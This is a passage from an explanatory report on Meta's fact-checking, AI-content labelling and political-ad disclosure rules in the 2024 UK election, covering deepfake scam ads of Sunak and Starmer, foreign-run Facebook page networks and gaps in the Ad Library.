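The fraction also seems to compare AI content on only political and social subjects with misinformation on all subjects. As Clegg worded it, the denominator is everything that fact-checkers rated as misinformation, which would include miracle cures and hoaxes about missing children. If, hypothetically, one rating in ten concerned politics or social issues, AI could account for almost 10% of the misinformation on those subjects and still make up less than 1% of the total.

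Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat* (2024) makes clear that the figure is also a share of ratings. Ratings are a poor guide to how many people saw something, because a fake with a million views and one with fifty might each produce a single rating. Clegg did not explain how Meta treated the near-identical copies that its software finds.

The figure also misses AI content that fact-checkers never rated, or rated without mentioning AI. Fact-checkers had limited time and rated only public posts. They did not use the Altered rating for media with an AI label. When they could not tell how someone had made a recording, as with the Streeting and Starmer clips, Meta may not have counted it as AI content. Most of these gaps would make the figure too low. However, deepfakes were a major worry in 2024, so fact-checkers may have looked for them in particular, which could make the figure too high.

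### Independent counts

Researchers outside Meta broadly agree with Clegg that there was not much deceptive AI content in the UK campaign. In Full Fact's annual report, Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute put the number of viral cases at 16. He told MPs in January 2025, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, that his team closely monitored published material about the use of AI in the campaign. The count therefore covers only fakes that someone had written about. His examples come from both Facebook and X, and he does not break the 16 down by platform, so the figure is not a count for Meta alone.

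McLoughlin (2024), in *The threat to democracy that wasn't?*, also found few cases of AI disinformation. Most were crude financial scams in Facebook's Ad Library. The most common use of AI he saw was satire and fan art, such as a deepfake of Nigel Farage blowing up Rishi Sunak's base in the video game Minecraft. He cautioned that disinformation may have spread through private groups, which researchers struggle to enter.

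Full Fact thought that party spin and cheapfakes mattered more than deepfakes. In one popular clip, made without AI, the Labour politician Rachel Reeves appeared lost for words when an interviewer asked about the public finances. The full footage showed that a technical fault had delayed the question.

Surveys differ on how many people encountered political deepfakes. In the Turing Institute's survey of more than 1,400 people, 5.7% recalled a viral political deepfake. After the election, the Electoral Commission found that around a quarter of people said they had seen or heard a deepfake about it, according to its chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, in Full Fact's report.

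Part of the gap probably comes from differences in the survey questions. The Commission's figure covers any deepfake photo, video or audio clip about the election, so someone who had seen a joke deepfake of Farage in Minecraft could truthfully say yes. The Turing figure covers only deepfakes that had gone viral. Respondents also have to recognise a deepfake to report one. Some will have mistaken a cheapfake or a genuine clip for AI, and anyone fooled by a good fake would have answered no. Stockwell found that some users were unsure whether election material was real, even when others had verified it as fake.

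The surveys are consistent with a low number of cases, because a few fakes can reach many people. They cannot show how many of those people were on Facebook or Instagram, or whether they saw a label or fact-check.

Some of the harm falls outside all of these measures. Stockwell reported deepfake pornography of female politicians, which can distress its targets and put other women off standing even if no viewer thinks it is real. He also described a candidate who was abused online after people wrongly concluded from a profile picture that looked edited that he did not exist.

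The low numbers do not show that Meta's safeguards worked. Meta would need to show that people tried to spread deceptive AI content and that its measures stopped them or limited the audience. The only figure of this kind in Clegg's review is for American politicians. In the month before the US vote, Meta's image generator rejected 590,000 requests for pictures of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris and three others. In the UK, few people may have tried. McLoughlin suspected that deepfake video was not yet convincing enough, and Stockwell noted that people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them. In either case, the campaign would not have tested Meta's safeguards much.

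### The programme after the election

On 7 January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. He said fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they created. Weeks earlier, Meta had told the UK government that the programme was a "key part" of its approach to misinformation. Full Fact rejected the charge of bias and said Meta had offered no proof.

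Meta chose to replace the American fact-checkers with Community Notes, a system modelled on X's in which users add context to posts. This system may answer some objections to letting a few paid organisations judge what is true. Full Fact worries most that a note appears only if users agree on it, so a harmful post may stay in people's feeds with no note and no loss of reach. The charity wants fact-checkers to have a formal role in any such system.

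Meta said in April 2025 that it would improve Community Notes in the US before taking it to other countries. FinanzNachrichten's *Meta* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Meta was planning a trial in 16 South American countries, and the Oversight Board warned against abolishing independent fact-checks.

Meta's fact-checking programme lasted longer in Britain than in America. Full Fact's *Social media*, its list of checks for Meta, includes one from 5 May 2026 on a picture of Scotland's first minister, John Swinney, that his party had edited. Press Gazette also describes Meta's funding of the charity as continuing. It is less clear whether the programme was still running in the UK at the end of 2026, or whether Reuters, Logically Facts and FactCheckNI have all stayed in it since Full Fact's 2025 report, which counted four UK partners.

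## Political ads: disclosure rules, scam deepfakes and foreign-run pages

The Conservatives' ULEZ ads may have misled voters, but anyone could look them up in the Ad Library and see who had paid for them. Meta's rules for political advertisers work reasonably well for parties, which have reputations to protect. The ads that caused the most alarm in 2024 came from scammers and people running anonymous pages, who had strong reasons to avoid the rules.

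### What an advertiser had to do

Stimson had listed the basic steps for political advertisers: an identity check, proof of UK residence and a "Paid for by" line. The policy behind these steps, Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics*, covers ads by or about candidates, parties and political figures, and ads about elections or social issues. It exempts some news publishers from authorisation.

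If an advertiser leaves out the line, Meta is supposed to reject the ad during review. If Meta notices the omission only after the ad starts running, it stops the ad and adds it to the Ad Library.

The AI ad disclosure covered the faked people, invented events and altered footage on Clegg's list, as well as realistic depictions of something that had allegedly happened, such as a reconstruction of a rumoured meeting. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that edits "inconsequential or immaterial" to the ad's claim were exempt. Klepper (2023), in *Meta updates AI deepfake policy for political ads*, gave resizing and sharpening as examples.

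The rule covered content altered "by AI or other methods", according to Social Media Today, so an ad altered without AI could also need a declaration. Viewers would see the notice when they clicked on the ad, Klepper wrote, and it would also appear in the Ad Library. Meta would reject any undeclared ad it found and could penalise advertisers who repeatedly failed to declare.

The digital imprint is a separate requirement, and the duty to include it falls on campaigners, not on Meta.

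| Disclosure | Who requires it | What it covers | What the viewer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paid for by" line | Meta | Paid ads about politics, elections or social issues | Who is responsible for the ad |
| AI ad disclosure | Meta | The same ads, when they contain certain realistic altered or invented media | That the advertiser created or altered the content digitally |
| Digital imprint | UK law | Paid political material from anyone, and unpaid election material from parties, candidates and other registered campaigners | The name and address of the promoter and of anyone they are acting for |

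Compliance with the imprint law was patchy. Dommett, Luke and Gordon (2025), in *Making elections more transparent?*, checked material from 22 national parties, 84 local parties, 134 candidates and 58 campaign groups. They sampled Facebook ads and posts on Facebook, Instagram, X and TikTok, taking one item per account in each format, where possible from the day before the vote. Only 56 of the 991 items that needed an imprint (5.7%) fully met the Electoral Commission's guidance as the researchers read it. Those items had a legible imprint in the material, visible without a click and for more than five seconds. Another 29% had a legible imprint one click away, which the guidance allows only when including it in the material is not reasonably practicable.

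Of the 172 Facebook ads that needed an imprint, 147 (85.5%) had one in some form, compared with 69.4% of Facebook posts and 57.1% of Instagram posts. However, the researchers judged more than half of the imprints on Facebook ads illegible, often because the text was tiny. Some imprints were inside videos that did not play automatically, so seeing them took an extra click.

The 5.7% figure depends on a strict reading. The Commission had not defined "legible" or set a minimum time on screen, so Dommett and colleagues had to choose their own tests. But they sampled mostly established campaigners with reputations to lose, and thought that others might comply even less.

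### Three-quarters of the tracked money

Campaigners spent £11.2 million on Meta and Google ads between 22 May and 4 July, £8.5 million of it on Meta, according to Who Targets Me (2024), a group that tracks online political advertising. On Meta, Labour spent £3.9 million, the Conservatives £2 million and Reform UK £625,000. The £11.2 million excludes spending with smaller sellers of digital ads, such as Spotify.

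Researchers can follow this spending because Meta publishes it, and Who Targets Me considered Google's transparency weaker. Stimson promised that people could "see information about targeting", but that information was only partly useful. Advertisers can aim ads at a Custom Audience, a group they define with their own data, and Meta does not tell the public what that data contains. The Conservatives aimed some ads at as few as 100 people. When Who Targets Me asked why the party was advertising in seats it could not win, people inside the campaign replied that the ads were "very targeted", a claim outsiders could not check.

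Advertisers spent more on polling day than on any other day of the campaign, with over £1.1 million going to ads across Meta and Google. Meta (2026) says it blocks new political ads in the final week of US campaigns because there may not be enough time to contest new claims. Stimson announced no such pause for the UK, though the same reasoning seems to apply there.

Nobody appears to have published a count of UK election ads that carried the AI disclosure, and outsiders would struggle to produce one. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) note in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* that earlier researchers had to look through Meta's and Google's ad libraries by hand because they could not automate the search for digitally altered material, so their samples were small. Meta receives the declarations from advertisers, so it could presumably publish a total.

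A total would still include only the advertisers who disclosed their use of AI. Gueorguieva and colleagues studied the websites, emails and X posts of 12,977 American candidates and found that campaigns using AI-generated content often did not disclose it. The study covered a different country and different material from Meta's UK political ads, and much of the AI content was probably too innocuous for any rule to require disclosure.

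Who Targets Me concluded that neither the parties nor anyone trying to interfere had made real use of AI in the election. It thought the risks were too great for parties and the tools not yet good enough. The group watched the parties' ads throughout the campaign and is probably right about them, but its conclusion is less convincing about people trying to interfere.

### Deepfake politicians selling investments

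In January 2024 Fenimore Harper, a media research firm run by a former Downing Street communications adviser, published *Over 100 Deep-Faked Rishi Sunak Ads Found on Meta’s Advertising Platform* (2024). The firm had found 143 deepfake video ads of Sunak in Meta's Ad Library from the month to 8 January. In one, a fake BBC newsreader announced that Sunak had secretly been earning "colossal sums" from a project meant for ordinary people. A fake Sunak then recommended the scheme, an investment scam called Quantum AI.

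The ads came from 75 Facebook pages. Some seemed to belong to real businesses, including a film company in São Paulo and a printer in Bangladesh, so the scammers may have taken over their accounts. Few of the ads appeared to have been removed.

The firm repeated its analysis after the election. Fenimore Harper's *43% of Meta Ads about Starmer Contain Harmful Financial Disinformation* covers 5 July to 5 August 2024, when 595 ads on Meta mentioned the new prime minister. Of these, 259 promoted a fraudulent trading platform, Immediate Edge. One deepfake Starmer promised viewers £1,000 a day, and in another ad Prince William appeared to endorse the scheme. The firm used Llama, Meta's own AI model, to give each ad a fraud score, and found at least 15 more running on 9 August. It offers this kind of monitoring to clients, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but the exercise makes it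 harder to argue that Meta could not have spotted the ads.

The 43% figure measures the share of ads, not views, and comes from the month after polling day, when parties had little reason to advertise. During the campaign, the Conservatives alone ran several thousand attack ads on Meta, so 259 scam ads would have been a much smaller share of the total.

Fenimore Harper estimates that the ads reached "up to" 462,000 people for Sunak and 891,834 for Starmer. These totals are upper limits for the ads it found, and the real audiences were probably a good deal smaller. For each political ad, Meta publishes only a range of impressions, or times the ad appeared on a screen, and the firm used the top of each range. An ad listed at between 1,000 and 5,000 impressions would count as 5,000 even if the true number was 1,100. One person can also account for several impressions.

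The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom, investigated the same scam in *Doctored footage and hijacked accounts* (June 2024). It traced a fake Starmer video to a real speech he had given in Scotland about energy. It found 321 UK ads for Quantum AI classed as political or social, with up to 1.2 million views in total. It also found identical videos that were classed differently, so one copy of a deepfake could be in the permanent record while another was not.

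*Facebook failed to block thousands of political ads peddling false information*, a wider audit by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, covered five months of ads in the Ad Library featuring 20 European politicians. Reporters found more than 8,000 misleading ads, mostly for investment scams, and more than 10,000 that broke Meta's rule on labelling political ads. Meta had taken down 38 of the 537 ads posted by one account. The reporters chose the politicians because scammers were already using them, so the results do not show how common such ads were overall.

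Meta told the Bureau that its systems had caught and removed almost all of these ads when they ran. But when the reporters did their analysis, Meta appeared to have acted on fewer than half. The UK was an exception. Meta had removed 94% of the ads there, compared with 26% in the Netherlands and 20% in Spain.

Meta may have tried harder in Britain, but the 94% figure could also overstate how well it did. In the UK, an ad that nobody classes as political leaves the Ad Library when it stops running, while one that Meta catches without a disclaimer goes into the permanent record. Reporters looking back over five months might therefore have seen most of the UK ads that Meta caught and few of those it missed. EU law requires large platforms to keep a public record of all ads for a year, so reporters could still have counted the missed ads in the Netherlands and Spain. The Bureau did not say how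 many UK ads the 94% was based on, or how long they had run before Meta removed them.

These audits cover little of the campaign. Fenimore Harper's first period ended more than four months before Sunak called the election, and its second began the day after the vote. The Bureau's five months overlapped with at most about the first two weeks of the campaign. McLoughlin found that financial scams made up most of the AI disinformation he saw, which suggests that they continued between Fenimore Harper's two periods.

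The scammers also wanted money rather than votes. A voter who saw the fake Starmer might have lost their savings without changing their mind about Labour, although a report that the prime minister had been secretly enriching himself could damage him whatever its purpose. The scams are better evidence about Meta's ability to catch deepfakes in ads than about attempts to sway the election. Scammers were never going to fill in the AI ad disclosure, so catching their ads depended on Meta's own checks.

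### The pages run from Nigeria

Five days before the vote, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) named five Facebook pages that had posted about British politics and appeared to be run mostly from Nigeria. According to The Herald, the ABC had linked the pages through their administrators' locations, paid ads and often synchronised posts. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism was investigating the same network and reported in *Anti-Ukraine Facebook network targeting UK voters on left and right* that it had identified six pages with over 200,000 followers in total.

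The four larger pages backed Reform UK and attacked migrants and Muslims. The other two supported liberal migration policies and criticised right-wing parties. All six opposed Ukraine.

There is good evidence that someone coordinated the six pages. All six were created or repurposed within one week in August 2023, and each had at least one administrator in Nigeria. They posted similar material at similar times. In June 2024, two of them posted the same viral image within a day of each other, one to mock Labour and the other to mock Reform.

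The evidence for a Russian connection is much weaker. Pierre Vaux, a researcher at the Centre for Information Resilience, told the Bureau that promoting opposite sides at once was typical of Russian operations, but that other actors might do it too. One page had the same phone number as a Nigerian man who had worked for a technology company in Belgrade, and Russia has used Serbian organisations to spread propaganda before. None of this shows who paid for the pages. The deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, nevertheless called the activity "a classic example from the Russian playbook". On 30 June, Durrant (2024) reported in *Claims about Russian interference in General Election ‘cobblers’, says Farage* that Farage had dismissed the idea as "cobblers".

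The pages ran dozens of political ads without a "Paid for by" line. One, from a campaign that began on 26 June, showed Farage drinking a pint above the words "The people's champion". Meta removed some of the ads but missed others. The advertisers seem to have escaped detection by setting up the political ads as promotions for the pages themselves.

Running the ads without a political label also avoided the identity check. Someone in Nigeria should not have been able to prove UK residence, but Meta asks for that proof only when the advertiser or Meta's own systems class an ad as political. The unlabelled ads probably broke the law, because the imprint rule covers paid political material from anyone. Chadwick and Jennings (2024), in *Universities must lend their weight to combating AI disinformation*, describe some of the network's unlabelled ads as illegal.

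Chadwick and Jennings also write that AI-generated images were common in the network, including pictures of asylum seekers massing at the coast. ABC published one showing several crowded dinghies near chalk cliffs. But they add that much of the campaign's AI imagery was not photorealistic, and the AI ad disclosure would not have applied to such pictures even in a properly declared ad. It is unclear how many of the network's AI images appeared in ads.

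Over the weekend of ABC's report, Meta removed the pages ABC had named, and it removed another after the Bureau got in touch. Meta said the pages had deceived people by posing as UK-based. It also said most of their followers were outside the UK, mainly in Vietnam, which suggested that someone had inflated the numbers. In a sample of the 600 accounts that engaged most with the pages, Vaux found that most gave a UK location. Both could be true if the followers were largely fake but the commenters were not. The pages had been up for ten months, and Meta acted within days of journalists pointing them out.

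### Ads that leave no record

The campaign that included the ad with Farage's pint began on 26 June, and the ad disappeared from the Ad Library the next day. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) explains that ads not classed as political are visible there only while they run, and without data on spending or targeting. The Bureau's "dozens" are therefore only the ads its reporters happened to find, and nobody can now search the library for the rest.

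The Ad Library keeps political ads that advertisers declare or Meta catches, but the ones Meta misses disappear. A researcher who searched it today for undeclared political ads from June 2024 would therefore mainly find the ones Meta caught. The £8.5 million spending figure is also incomplete, because it excludes money spent on ads that nobody classed as political.

Research elsewhere suggests that the gap could be large. *Political Advertising on Facebook During the 2022 Australian Federal Election* (2025) cites an estimate that Meta's systems fail to detect 92.3% of undeclared political ads in the EU. This is not the share of all political ads that Meta misses, because it excludes those that advertisers declared properly. No comparable estimate seems to exist for the UK.

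### A larger network in 2025

The weakness remained more than a year after the election. *Hate for profit* (2025), an investigation by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue with the Bureau, identified 89 Facebook pages and 39 groups run from Sri Lanka. Together they had about 1.6 million followers and members, and most pushed anti-migrant content aimed at the UK. Fifty-six of the pages had run ads, including political ads that appeared to break Meta's rules. One that Meta had not moderated showed an AI-generated Starmer and Sadiq Khan in prison uniforms. Another included the words "stop voting for liars in power".

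The investigators also found no AI labels on the network's realistic AI images. They started with a few suspicious pages and worked outwards, so their findings describe one network, not British political advertising in general.

The motive seems to have been money. A man in Sri Lanka ran an online academy that taught people how to earn from Facebook posts, and recommended political topics because they spread quickly. Some pages occasionally posted in favour of immigration, which ISD took as a further sign of a profit motive. In 2024 experts had read similar two-sided posting on the Nigeria-run pages as a sign of Russian influence. The later case makes such posting weaker evidence of Russian involvement, but it does not show that the Nigeria-run pages were also commercial or explain their shared hostility to Ukraine. The Vietnamese-linked pages that Full Fact exposed in May 2026 are another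 reminder that foreign-run political pages need not belong to a foreign state.

Meta has since narrowed its AI disclosure rule for ads from anything "digitally created or altered" to content made or edited with "third-party generative AI tools". Under that wording, advertisers no longer have to disclose that they used ordinary editing software to make a politician appear to say something they didn't. Meta says it has also started using facial recognition to find scam ads that misuse public figures' images.

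Since 1 June 2026 Meta has checked ads for signs of AI tools other than its own, without waiting for advertisers to declare them. This could help with pages like the Sri Lankan ones, because the check is not limited to ads classed as political. But viewers have to open a menu on the ad to find the label, which does not identify who paid for the ad.
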